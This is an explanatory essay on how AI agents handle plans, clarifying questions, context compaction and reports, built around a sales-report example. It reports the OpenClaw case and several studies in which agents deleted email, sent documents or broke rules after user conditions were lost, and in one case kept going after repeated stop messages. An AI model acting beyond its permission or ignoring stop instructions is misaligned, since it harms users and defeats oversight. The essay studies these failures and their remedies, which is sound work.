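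People got the right final answer 71% of the time with the basic system and 64% with the advanced one. With 52 answers on each side, that is a difference of four answers, too small to conclude that the extra tools did harm. But the tools didn't produce the expected improvement, and people performed an average of 45 editing operations with them, compared with 30 without. Participants found hand editing more work than writing a message, but felt that it matched their intentions better. One described asking the model to rewrite everything as "rolling a dice".

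In a separate test without live users, He, Kim and colleagues damaged good plans in known ways and asked a model to repair them. On arithmetic problems, the repaired plans led to the right answer 84% of the time when the model rewrote the whole plan, 65.7% when it saw the whole plan but could rewrite only the selected part, and 54.5% when it saw and rewrote only that part. Even when the model rewrote the whole plan, it left at least 97% of the other steps unchanged on average in these artificial cases.

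An agent can misread a correction too. If the sales requester selected only the step about January to March and wrote "use fiscal dates", an agent that could not see the other steps might correct the first quarter and leave the others on calendar dates. The requester could catch this by looking at the revised plan, but three people in the Magentic-UI study found it excessive to approve a new plan after asking for the change themselves. Participants in both studies wanted to see more clearly what had changed. Highlighting the altered dates would let the requester check the correction without rereading the whole plan.

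### When acceptance shows agreement

Only 10 of the 24 participants in Kumar and colleagues' study changed the first plan they saw, whether by message or by editing it. The other 14 may have agreed with the plan, since they had already answered questions about what they wanted and most of them liked the result. Or they may have accepted whatever looked reasonable. Kumar and colleagues raise this second possibility, suggesting that the agent's choice of questions and steps may have shaped the outcome more than the user did.

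Traum's test for a fitting next move, applied to a plan, is whether the requester would still have pressed "accept" if the agent had written something else. Answering "February to April" makes sense only as a response to a question about dates, so it is good evidence that the requester has considered them. Pressing "accept" would fit almost any plan, so the agent cannot tell from the click whether the requester read the line about quarters.

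An edit is stronger evidence, but mainly about the part that the requester edited. Someone who changes the report's title has not necessarily checked the dates. Attention can also fade. He, Kim and colleagues saw people check intermediate results carefully early in a session and later accept plausible ones without checking, even though their job was to find and correct errors. These participants had also said that they usually verify what a language model tells them.

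An agent could get better evidence of agreement by asking the requester to choose where the request leaves an important point open. "Should the first quarter be January to March or February to April?" takes a few seconds to answer but requires the requester to think about the dates. The agent could leave routine steps in the plan for anyone who wants to read them. If it asked about every detail, people would soon answer those questions by reflex too. The agent should choose its questions by the grounding criterion. It should ask about the quarter, because a wrong one would spoil every total, but it can list the colour of a chart in the plan as an assumption.

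## When an agent should stop and ask

An agent can decide which doubts to ask about by comparing the time and effort a question would take with the harm a wrong guess would do, weighted by how likely the guess is to be wrong.

### The ask-or-assume rule

An agent should ask when the chance that its default reading is wrong, multiplied by the time that error would waste, exceeds the time lost by asking. Suppose the sales agent would use calendar quarters by default, and there is a 25% chance that the requester means something else. A wrong report wastes 80 minutes of the requester's time: 40 to notice the error and trace its cause, and 40 to get a new version and check it. Assuming therefore wastes 20 minutes on average. If the agent asks, the requester loses 5 minutes by answering at once, or 35 if the work stalls overnight. These figures, and the others in the table, are illustrative.

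| What the agent does | Cost if calendar quarters are right (75%) | Cost if they are wrong (25%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes calendar quarters and says nothing | 0 minutes | 80 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Asks and gets an answer at once | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Asks and stops work until morning | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Goes on under a stated assumption | 1 | 41 | 11 |
| Prepares both versions | 6 | 6 | 6 |

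The agent should ask while the requester is still at their desk, but it should not stop overnight to wait for an answer. With these numbers, asking immediately is better than guessing silently when the chance of error is above about 6%, but stopping overnight is better only above about 44%. At a 25% chance of error, stopping overnight would be worthwhile if a wrong report did harm equivalent to losing more than 140 minutes, as it might if the figures went straight to investors.

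An agent can continue under a stated assumption by putting a line such as "I used calendar quarters" at the top of its report. The error is just as likely as with a silent guess, but the requester sees it immediately and saves the 40 minutes of noticing and tracing it. This weakens the case for asking, because a question should be better than the best alternative. An immediate question is better than a stated assumption only when the chance of error is above 10%. Stating the assumption works poorly if the requester is likely to skip that line, or if the agent is about to do something irreversible, such as sending the totals to a client.

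When there is only one doubt to settle, preparing both versions takes little more time than getting an immediate answer, and nobody has to be available in the evening. The 6 minutes cover choosing a version and making sure the other one doesn't circulate.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, state the rule more generally. An agent has beliefs *b* about what the user wants, and V(b) is the expected value of the best action it could take on those beliefs. V_post(b, q) is the expected value of its best action once it has an answer to question *q*. The value of the question is the difference:

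VoI(q) = V_post(b, q) − V(b)

The agent asks only if the answer is expected to save more time than asking takes. In the sales example, V(b) is −20 minutes and a reliable answer raises it to zero, so asking would save 20 minutes on average. If the requester gave the wrong answer one time in ten, the agent would still lose 8 minutes on average, and asking would save only 12. A question is worth nothing if the agent would do the same thing whatever the answer.

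A simpler approach is to ask whenever the agent's confidence falls below some threshold, but that ignores the stakes. Dong and colleagues tested both approaches on a mix of two tasks, guessing animals, where a right answer was worth 1 point, and diagnosing diseases, where it was worth 10. When the penalty for asking was very small, their method scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best-tuned threshold. Their method matched or beat the best-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 test conditions. The tests used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now old.

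The rule's weak point is its probability estimate. In Dong and colleagues' method, the language model estimates how likely each interpretation is, so the rule can help only with ambiguities the agent has already noticed. An agent that has never considered fiscal quarters will put the chance of error near zero and see no reason to ask.

### What a question costs the requester

In the example, a question takes 5 minutes if the person asked is free to answer it. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how agents handle missing information, lists three drawbacks of asking: it interrupts the person, it delays the work, and an agent that asks too much loses trust.

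How much an interruption disrupts people's work depends partly on when it comes. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2004 study by Adamczyk and Bailey that found this effect of timing, and a 2008 study by Mark, Gudith and Klocke that found interrupted people worked faster but under more stress. Counting only lost minutes may therefore understate the harm an interruption does.

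For developers who need 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption while fixing bugs, the 5-minute question about quarters would take up 15 to 20 minutes in total. A silent guess would waste about as much time, and a stated assumption would waste less. Asking takes the least time before the requester has turned to something else, which is also when the agent has the least work to redo.

Some questions also take more effort than others. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) counts one unit of effort for each question, up to one more if it is hard to read, and up to one more if it is avoidable. For example, asking a customer to confirm their only order is avoidable, but asking them to approve a replacement is not, because only they can approve it. A language model scored the questions. People then compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions,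 and when they thought one took more effort, their choice matched the scores 75% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues then limited eight models to between one and three questions per task in customer service and shopping, with simulated users. The limits cut the burden on users by 36–73%, while the agents kept 86–94% of their task score with unlimited questions. This suggests that agents can drop many of their questions. However, the dropped questions may have provided more than 6–14% of the benefit of asking, because part of the score comes from tasks that an agent would have completed without asking anything.

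### Asking without stopping

The overnight question delays the task only because the agent stops work. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that can keep working. In each period, an agent can search existing records for the missing detail or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also post a question to a person who checks in only occasionally. The model has separate penalties for notifying the person, taking their time to answer, and delay.

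Wang and colleagues prove that an agent should sometimes ask sooner when it has other work to do. Searching the records would delay that work, but the agent can continue it while waiting for a reply. An agent with nothing else to do may as well search before bothering anyone. In one of their examples, giving the agent one more unit of independent work raised the chance that the person had to answer from 50% to 75%, even though the agent acted optimally in both cases.

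The agent can also withdraw its question if it finds the answer first. This reduces the overall burden but can increase the number of questions people answer, because asking early is less of a commitment. A low question count therefore doesn't always indicate a well-designed agent.

The sales agent could post its question in the evening, collect the records, look for the company's fiscal calendar, and leave the quarterly totals until last. Suppose there is an even chance that the requester replies that evening, in which case 5 minutes are lost. If they don't, the agent goes on under a stated assumption, and an average of 11 minutes are lost. The average loss is then 8 minutes, compared with 11 for the stated assumption alone. If the agent finds the fiscal calendar first, the requester doesn't need to answer.

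Priorities change again when one person oversees several agents. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, the person should help the agent with an urgent task first when only one other agent is waiting. If a third agent has a question that only the person can answer, the urgent agent should search its records instead, because it will probably find what it needs there. Because the best order depends on which other agents are waiting, no method that scores each question separately can always get it right. The model assumes that answers are always correct and that agents know how likely they are to find what they need, which is rarely true in practice.

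### How an answer loses value as the work goes on

Gulati and colleagues open with the same misunderstanding as the sales example: an agent spends 30 actions on the wrong table because the user meant fiscal quarters. They propose an upper limit on what a clarification is worth at time *t*:

VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0)(1 − C(t))

VOI(0) is the answer's value at the start, and C(t) is the share of the work that the agent has already committed based on a guess. If the answer about quarters would save 20 minutes at the start, it can save at most 10 once half the work depends on the guess. Once that share passes three-quarters, a 5-minute question takes more time than its answer can save.

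The paper defines C as the fraction of the actions so far that depend on the missing information. Taken literally, this would make a clarification worthless if the first action depended on it, so C makes more sense as a share of the whole job. The formula also assumes that the agent cannot undo committed work, so the limit may be too low for a task like calculating sales totals, which an agent can redo in seconds.

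Gulati and colleagues expected the decline to depend on what was missing. An unclear goal affects almost every step, so a late answer should help little. A missing input, such as the location of a file, affects only some steps, and an agent can often find it by looking. The other two kinds of missing information are constraints (rules or limits on the work) and context (background knowledge). The company's fiscal calendar could count as either.

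They tested this on 84 task variants, each with some information removed. The tasks came from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work; and SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of code repairs. They ran three or four models on each benchmark, for over 6,000 runs. In some runs the agent had the full request, and in others it never got the missing information.

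In the remaining runs, an automatic message supplied the information at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the usual length of a fully informed run. A typical message began "By the way" and named the file format the user wanted. The agents could not ask questions, so these runs measure the value of an answer, not the agents' skill at asking. Each figure below is the percentage of cases (one task variant with one model) in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

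| Benchmark | Missing information (cases) | Full request | Told at 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | Goal (18) | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| MCP-Atlas | Input (28) | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| MCP-Atlas | Constraint (23) | 12 | 17 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 12 |
| MCP-Atlas | Context (5) | 80 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
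| TheAgentCompany | Goal (65) | 20 | 11 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| TheAgentCompany | Input (50) | 29 | 23 | 21 | 25 | 21 | 21 | 19 |
| TheAgentCompany | Constraint (15) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Goal (21) | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Input (24) | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Constraint (31) | 81 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 56 |
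| SWE-Bench Pro | Context (12) | 67 | 92 | 92 | 67 | 92 | 92 | 75 |

The pattern is clearest for missing goals on MCP-Atlas, where an early answer restored almost all of the lost success but one that came at 70% of the work made no difference. In one task, the user wanted data in a form suited to a spreadsheet, and agents that had to guess produced JSON, a format meant mainly for programs. Agents that got the answer at 10% of the work used the right format from the start. When the answer came at 50%, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions. On the same benchmark, answers about missing inputs lost their value more gradually, though the benefit was small after the first 10%.

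The results of Gulati and colleagues don't support the claim in their summary that any clarification after the halfway point leaves the agent worse off than none. Of the 22 figures for clarification at 70% and 90% of the work, 12 are above the figure for agents that never got the information, four equal it and six are below. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that received a missing constraint at 90% of the work succeeded in 68% of cases, compared with 56% without it. Most of the apparent harm is small. The fall from 33% to 25% for missing inputs is about two cases out of 28, and the fall from 60% to 40% for missing context is one case out of five.

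The SWE-Bench Pro results may make late answers look better than they are. Some of those tasks took a single action, so the message arrived at the same moment in every condition, including "90%". Several results are higher than those for the full request, perhaps because a separate message is more noticeable than a detail in a long prompt. Late answers can also cause errors. When agents learned halfway through a budget report that all figures should be in thousands, they sometimes made rounding errors while converting what they had written. The results support asking early about goals, but they don't establish a general point after which an answer is useless or harmful.

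Late answers waste more work. On TheAgentCompany, the share of earlier actions that a fully informed agent would not have taken rose from zero when the answer came 10% of the way through the task to 21.7% when it came 90% of the way through. Some of those actions may still have been useful, such as looking through a database to see what it contained.

An agent can't ask everything at the start because some gaps appear only once it has begun. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) put three to five gaps into each of 300 coding and database tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the request. So a requester who is about to leave could gain a good deal by staying while the agent first looks through the files.

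### How often agents ask

Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany tasks, 100 per model, in which agents could ask a simulated user for the missing information. The agents' instructions warned that critical information might be missing and told them to ask for it. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came 43% of the way through for GPT-5.2 and halfway through for Claude, which is late for a question about the goal.

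Claude successfully completed 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 only 3%, so asking more did not guarantee better results. The models also differ in other ways, so this comparison cannot show whether Claude's questions were better.

The task variants came from a benchmark of 285 variants by Pu and colleagues. They made each variant by removing one or two pieces of information from a complete request, then ran agents on what was left. They sorted the variants by whether the agents always failed, got different results on different attempts, or reliably worked out what was missing. A language model that had the original request played the user and answered only questions about the missing pieces.

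On the MCP-Atlas tasks with incomplete requests, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 42% of cases when it could not ask questions and 74% when it could. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 47% to 78%. Both had succeeded in every case when given the complete request, so asking questions recovered more than half of the loss. GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of runs and Opus in 73%. In the code repairs, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and rose from 69% to 91%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and stayed at 79%.

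Pu and colleagues describe GPT-5.2 as asking too much, partly because it gained less from each question than most of the other models. Under the ask-or-assume rule, a low average gain is not enough to show that a model asks too much. A model can have a high average by asking one obvious question and missing four others worth asking. GPT-5.2's extra questions were worth asking if the benefit of each one outweighed the burden of answering it, which depends on how busy the user is.

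A requester can change how readily an agent asks questions by telling it when they will be available. Pu and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 300 attempts at the MCP-Atlas tasks with different descriptions of the user. It asked 266 questions when the user was described as sitting beside it waiting to help, and 124 when the user was described as a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. With the executive, its partial task scores improved about two-thirds as much as they did with the attentive user.

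How often an agent asks seems to depend at least as much on the setup as on the model. On tasks from TheAgentCompany, Sonnet 4.5 asked in 79% of Pu and colleagues' runs but in only 23% of Gulati and colleagues' sessions. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five newer models in four harnesses, the software that manages a model's context and tools. The rate of asking varied more between harnesses than between models.

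Huang and colleagues' 20,160 runs also suggest that agents ask about the wrong gaps in their instructions. When the goal was unclear, the share of tasks that agents completed fell by 57.2 percentage points. When the constraints were unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that kept to the constraints, including those the agent had never been told, fell by 73 points. Huang and colleagues estimated that answering the agents' questions would let them finish much of the incomplete work but would not fix most of the broken constraints. One likely explanation is that agents ask when a gap stops them from working. The word "quarterly" would not stop an agent, because it could assume calendar quarters and finish the report.

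Newer models are much better at finding gaps that block a task. On Scale Labs' current leaderboard for *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, GPT-5.4 scores 9.67 and GPT-6 Astra 65.32, while Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.33 and Claude Fable 5.2 77.33. These appear to be the percentages of tasks that a model solved in at least one of three attempts, and no model can solve a task without resolving every gap in it. The instructions tell the model that a knowledgeable person is available, and asking questions doesn't lower this score, so we can infer little from the improvement about whether newer models can recognize when a question isn't worth asking.

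Recent agents still struggle when they lack information about what a particular person wants. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a language model play 44 users and put 74 web tasks in those users' own words. Nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met an average of 44% of the tasks' requirements, compared with 69% when they received the original instructions. Only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about something the user had left out. Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask a question did not make up the loss. In 59.9% of the runs that lost points, the agent had acted on what the user said and still got it wrong, so asking more questions would not have prevented every failure on its own.

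None of these benchmarks had real people answering the agents' questions, and most deliberately removed or obscured information. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by contrast, analysed about 500,000 real interactive sessions with Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. It also asked more often than people interrupted it. The software vendor Cosmic reports that on the most complex tasks, Claude asked questions in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted in 7.1%.

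This roughly fits the rule if harder tasks leave more room for serious mistakes. But only 13% of Claude's stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Another 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, which can also reveal what someone wants. The rest included requests for test results, passwords and approval. When people interrupted Claude, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Claude might have avoided some of those interruptions by asking first.

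Claude classified the sessions, and Anthropic warns that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so most of these users were probably close enough to answer quickly. Asking them a question took about as long as the 5 minutes in the sales example, or less. An agent that asked just as readily at midnight, and stopped work each time, would often lose the 35 minutes instead.

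## Instructions lost while the work goes on

Asking a question settles a point only while both sides remember the answer. Suppose the sales requester tells the agent to use fiscal quarters and adds, "Don't send the report to the regional managers until I've approved it." The agent agrees, so the condition is now common ground, and the requester goes home. A few hours later, the agent may have lost the condition while the requester still relies on it.

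### How compaction drops a condition

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. Long jobs produce more text than the window can hold, and context compaction lets the agent carry on:

1. The evening's conversation takes up a few lines of the window. Overnight, the agent opens thousands of sales records, which fill most of the rest.
2. When the window is nearly full, the software that runs the agent asks a model, usually the same one, to summarise the work so far.
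3. The software discards the older history and puts the summary in its place.
4. The agent continues from the summary. If the summary ends "Next steps: finish the fourth quarter, send the report to the regional managers", the agent has no reason to wait.

Developers try to keep conditions. OpenAI instructs its coding agent Codex to include "constraints, or user preferences" in the summary, according to the instructions reproduced in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026). But the model has to choose what to keep before it knows what will come up. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that each later compaction starts from the previous summary, so it can lose more information but can't recover what was already dropped.

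The requester usually gets no sign that an instruction has been lost. Chu (2026) observes in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* that the agent reads the summary as its own notes, often without any person seeing it. The requester's only evidence that the agent understood is the "okay" from the evening before, which is now out of date. A colleague who half remembered the condition could ask about it, but an agent whose summary omits it wouldn't know to ask.

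### The OpenClaw case

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, said that OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, had deleted email after she told it to wait. It had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue then asked it to check a real inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

The agent began running commands to delete old messages. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes a screenshot of the exchange. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what the agent was doing. Yue then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept going. Yue could not stop it using a phone, so Yue ran to the computer hosting the agent and shut it down there.

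Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue lost hundreds of emails. Afterwards, the agent told her that it had broken the instruction and had saved a hard rule in its memory to show the plan and get approval before acting.

According to Yue, the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which removed the original instruction. TechCrunch's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* could not independently verify what happened. Yue also thought a leftover "be proactive" instruction might have contributed. Yue had deleted every such instruction found in the agent's files before the incident, but may have missed one. Losing the original instruction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after three messages telling it to stop. It may not have read them until it had finished a batch of commands,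 but this isn't clear from the posts.

An experiment modelled on the case makes the explanation plausible. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent built on the open model gpt-oss-120b to review an inbox, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". After compaction, they sent it a scripted message to continue, which did not authorise any deletion. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted email afterwards in 30 of them.

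The summary had dropped the condition in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted email in 28 of them (37%). It deleted email in two of the sessions where the condition had survived (8%). In the other 47 sessions that lost the condition, a requester would have come back to an intact inbox and concluded that the agent could be trusted to wait.

### Which conditions disappear

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models on nine tasks, each pairing a rule with a later request to break it. In one task, the rule forbids sending email outside the company, and the user later asks the agent to send a contract to an outside lawyer. Chen compared what agents did with the rule in view, after compaction, and with no rule at all. In a fourth condition, the software pinned the rule by restoring its exact wording after compaction.

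| What the agent could see | Runs in which it broke the rule |
|---|---|
| No rule | 47% |
| The full history, including the rule | 0% |
| A summary of that history | 30% |
| A summary plus the pinned rule | 0% |

For 81 of the compacted runs, Chen had three models judge whether the summary included the rule. Agents never broke the rule in the 18 runs where it was included, but broke it in 40% of the 63 where it was left out. The model that wrote the summary affected how often the rule was broken more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's.

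Compaction increased violations most for rules that an agent could not have guessed. Violations of company policies, such as spending limits, rose from zero to 50%. Violations of rules against acts that models tend to refuse anyway, such as revealing a customer's social security number, rose by only 6 percentage points. The instruction "Wait for my approval" is closer to a company policy, because sending a finished report is normally helpful.

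The 30% figure is a poor guide to ordinary use because Chen's summaries were deliberately short and all the actions were simulated. When Chen varied the word limit, violations fell from 28% with 15-word summaries to 7% with 300-word ones.

Records of real work show a similar but smaller loss. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied 44 coding sessions from the SWE-chat collection in which compaction had occurred. One language model identified 269 conditions that users had set before compaction, and another checked whether the next summary kept them. The summaries dropped 19% of the conditions, or 24.5% according to a different judge. They lost 6.2% of requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone.

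Wang and colleagues found much heavier losses. On average, the summaries they tested kept only 17% of the conditions they had inserted into long histories. Those histories were often stitched together from separate conversations on similar topics, and most of the models writing the summaries were small, so Salle and colleagues' figure is the better guide to a real coding session, although it covers just one compaction. In a separate test with three rules against cheating on a programming task, summaries omitted an average of 0.92 rules at the first compaction and 1.93 by the tenth. Results varied widely by model, from 0.51 rules omitted per summary for Claude Opus 4.6 to 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

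Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task. To finish the sales report, an agent needs to know which quarters remain, but not that it has to wait. Broken constraints were already the most common complaint in coding sessions. Compaction could account for some of them, but neither study of real sessions measured how many.

### What a successor can rediscover

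After compaction, an agent is in much the same position as a different agent taking over the job, and can often work out what it has lost. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured how much effort this takes. They interrupted an agent at 181 points across 75 software repairs, froze the files, and had another agent finish the work. The interruptions came after the first edit, after the first test result, or after the first edit that followed a failed test.

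Every successor received the original task and the files as the first agent had left them. Some also received the first agent's full log, a free-form summary, or notes under fixed headings such as "remaining uncertainty". The table shows the median number of events, which are the successor's actions and the resulting outputs. The first agent always used a Qwen model.

| Given besides the task and files | Qwen successor | Gemma successor | Devstral successor |
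|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99 | 49 | 175 |
| Full log | 41 | 21 | 73 |
| Free-form summary | 53 | 33 | 123 |
| Notes under fixed headings | 55 | 39 | 125 |

Without a record, successors reread files, reran tests and tried to infer why the first agent had made its changes. They needed the most effort when the first agent had just responded to a failed test, because the files did not show what had failed. The full log saved the most events but made the median opening prompt about 87,000 characters long, compared with about 10,000 for either kind of notes.

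The records reduced the successors' effort more than they improved the results. Successors with only the files solved 34–46% of the tasks, and those with the full log solved 49–53%. The summaries and notes clearly raised the success rate only for Devstral. Some notes left out an exact test command or a warning, and some successors trusted a mistaken interpretation instead of checking it.

These successors could rediscover so much because the evidence was still in the files and they had the original request to check it against. A new agent taking over the sales report could also open the spreadsheet and see which quarters are complete. But it could not rediscover that the requester wanted to approve the report, because the sales records would be the same either way. Good results can hide the loss for the same reason. In Salle and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about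 as well with frequent compaction as with little or none, because they could recover what they needed from their own files.

### When "must" becomes "maybe"

A summary can mention a condition without preserving it. For example, "The requester would like to look over the report" mentions the review but omits the instruction to wait for approval.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied this change in simulated office tasks. In one task, someone wanted to send a document to a supplier, but a required security approval was missing. A reviewer with the full record correctly identified the problem. A model then wrote a handoff for another agent, which had to choose an action without seeing the company's policy. In the paper's example, the handoff described the approval as a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The receiving agent acknowledged that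 the approval was missing and asked to send the document anyway.

Sun and colleagues compared different handoffs for the same tasks, with the permissions unchanged. Agents never chose the forbidden action when the handoff passed on the condition intact. When the handoff left the approval for someone to sort out later, it weakened or lost the condition in 76.7% of cases, and agents chose the forbidden action in 60.8%. Repeated summarising weakened or lost the condition in 97.2% of cases, but agents chose the forbidden action in only 31.9%, so avoiding the forbidden action is poor evidence that the handoff preserved the condition.

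They then tried two kinds of remedy on 64 handoffs, most of them damaged. The first repaired the text by restoring four things: that the action must stop, what is missing, who can supply it, and what to do meanwhile. The second left the text alone and either told the agent to check for authorisation or showed it the result of a permission lookup.

| Remedy | Agent recognised the condition | Agent chose the forbidden action |
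|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| Repair the text | 99.2% | 0.0% |
| Tell the agent to check authorisation | 77.3% | 1.6% |
| Show the agent the permission result | 82.8% | 0.0% |

The repair and the permission checks both prevented almost all the forbidden actions, but only the repair would help the next agent that reads the same handoff. The permission checks also helped most agents recognise the condition. They were extra instructions and information, which the agents could in principle have ignored.

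A related comparison tested the two parts of the condition separately. With no repair, agents chose the forbidden action 81.2% of the time. Telling them only what was missing reduced this to 73.4%, while telling them only that the action must stop reduced it to 0%. For the sales report, "approval is still outstanding" is therefore a much weaker note than "do not send this until the requester approves it".

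The experiment made these failures more likely than in ordinary work, because the acting agent had instructions to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to let mere caveats stop it. The results show how much a handoff's wording matters when an agent relies on it, but they don't measure how often agents ignore approvals.

Summaries can also add agreements that nobody made. Chu had small open models do simulated office and coding tasks, and used two AI readers to check their summaries. The readers confirmed invented restrictions in 1.2% of one model's summaries and 2.4% of another's, and false approvals in 0.1% and 1.3%, respectively. In one case, a person had approved a change and then withdrawn the approval, but the summary still listed the approval. The next agent made the change in two of four runs, and in none when Chu replaced the sentence about the approval with filler. Like a lost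 condition, a false approval leaves the requester and the agent with different beliefs.

### Keeping both sides of the agreement

A remedy can keep the condition where the agent will read it, block the action regardless of what the agent has read, or show the requester that the condition still holds. No common remedy does all three.

| Remedy | Keeps the condition in the agent's view | Stops the act if the agent disregards it | Shows the requester that it still holds |
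|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned instruction | Yes | No | Only if the software displays it |
| Standing instruction file | Yes, if the software reloads the file | No | No, though the requester can read the file |
| Permission enforced outside the model | No | Yes, for the acts it covers | No |
| Requester restates the condition | Until the next compaction | No | Only if the agent's reply shows it |
| Agent restates the condition | Only if the agent still has it | No | Yes |

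Chen's pinned rules took up only about 47 tokens. They also did not make agents overcautious, since agents still completed 99% of the permitted actions in a separate test. But pinning requires an explicit rule, so it can't protect an expectation that the requester never put into words.

Software also has to identify which sentences to pin. Wang and colleagues used a small model that read only the user's messages and kept a separate list of conditions. The list captured over 90% of them. Models given the summary and the list picked the option that respected the condition in 93–96% of two-choice questions, compared with about 54%, close to chance, without the list.

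A list of conditions can go out of date, for instance when the requester writes, "Looks fine, go ahead and send it." Repeating the old conditions may then do harm. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) tested this with simulated purchasing records in which someone had changed a permission. The agent's memory allowed 4 of 756 unauthorised requests (0.5%) when no later message repeated the old permission, and 17.5% when two did. Software that pins conditions should therefore also record when the requester withdraws or changes one.

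Standing instruction files suit rules that apply to every job. Claude Code reads one called CLAUDE.md at the start of each session. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it also reloads the project's main copy from disk after compaction. Rules tied to particular files are reloaded only when the agent next opens a matching file, so Anthropic advises users to move any rule that must still apply after compaction into the main file. The requester could put "never email a report without approval" there, but would probably not think to write a file for a condition that applies to a single evening.

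The model can still disregard such a file. Anthropic's documentation describes these files as "context, not enforced configuration". For anything that must not happen, it recommends a hook, a small program that runs before an action and can block it. The hard rule that Yue's agent saved to its memory was also only text. Read-only access to the inbox would have protected the email whether the cause was compaction, a leftover instruction or something else.

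Blocking an action does not remind the agent of what was agreed, though. An agent that has forgotten why it must wait might treat a blocked email as a technical fault and put the report in a folder that the managers can open. An error message that gave the reason would help restore the shared understanding: "The requester must approve this report before anyone else sees it."

Restating the condition helps, but not reliably. In Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment, repeating it in the first message after compaction reduced the sessions with deletions from 30 in 100 to 13 in 100. A requester can't do this while asleep, and even when awake may not know that compaction has happened.

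The agent can do the restating instead. Before the requester leaves, it could write, "I'll save the report as a draft and send it only after you approve it." It could repeat this in each progress message, working from the pinned list rather than its own summary. If the agent wrote "I'll send the report when it's finished", the requester could object if they saw the message in time. Nobody reads the messages overnight, so there also needs to be a block on sending email, which the agent can't take back.

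## Reports that the requester cannot interpret

When the requester comes back in the morning, the agent hands the work back and becomes the speaker. It has to explain the outcome in one message to someone who has never seen the records and notes it worked with overnight. Like Clark and Krych's directors when they recorded their instructions, it has to guess what the other person won't understand.

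### Three properties of a report

A good report accurately describes what the agent did and found. It includes everything the requester needs, which is usually far less than everything the agent did. Someone who saw none of the work can understand the report and act on it.

A report can have two of these properties and lack the third. In the invented examples below, the agent has totalled sales by fiscal quarter and left out refunds.

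| Report | True | Complete | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| "FQ totals done under cfg_B, N3 applied." | Yes | Yes, since "N3" is the agent's name for leaving out refunds | No |
| "The totals for the four fiscal quarters are attached." | Yes | No, it doesn't mention refunds | Yes |
| "The fiscal totals are attached. They leave out refunds and match the company's ledger." | No, the agent never opened the ledger | Yes | Yes |

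How well an agent describes its work does not depend on how well it did the work, so an agent can finish a job and still report it badly.

### How often reports are unusable

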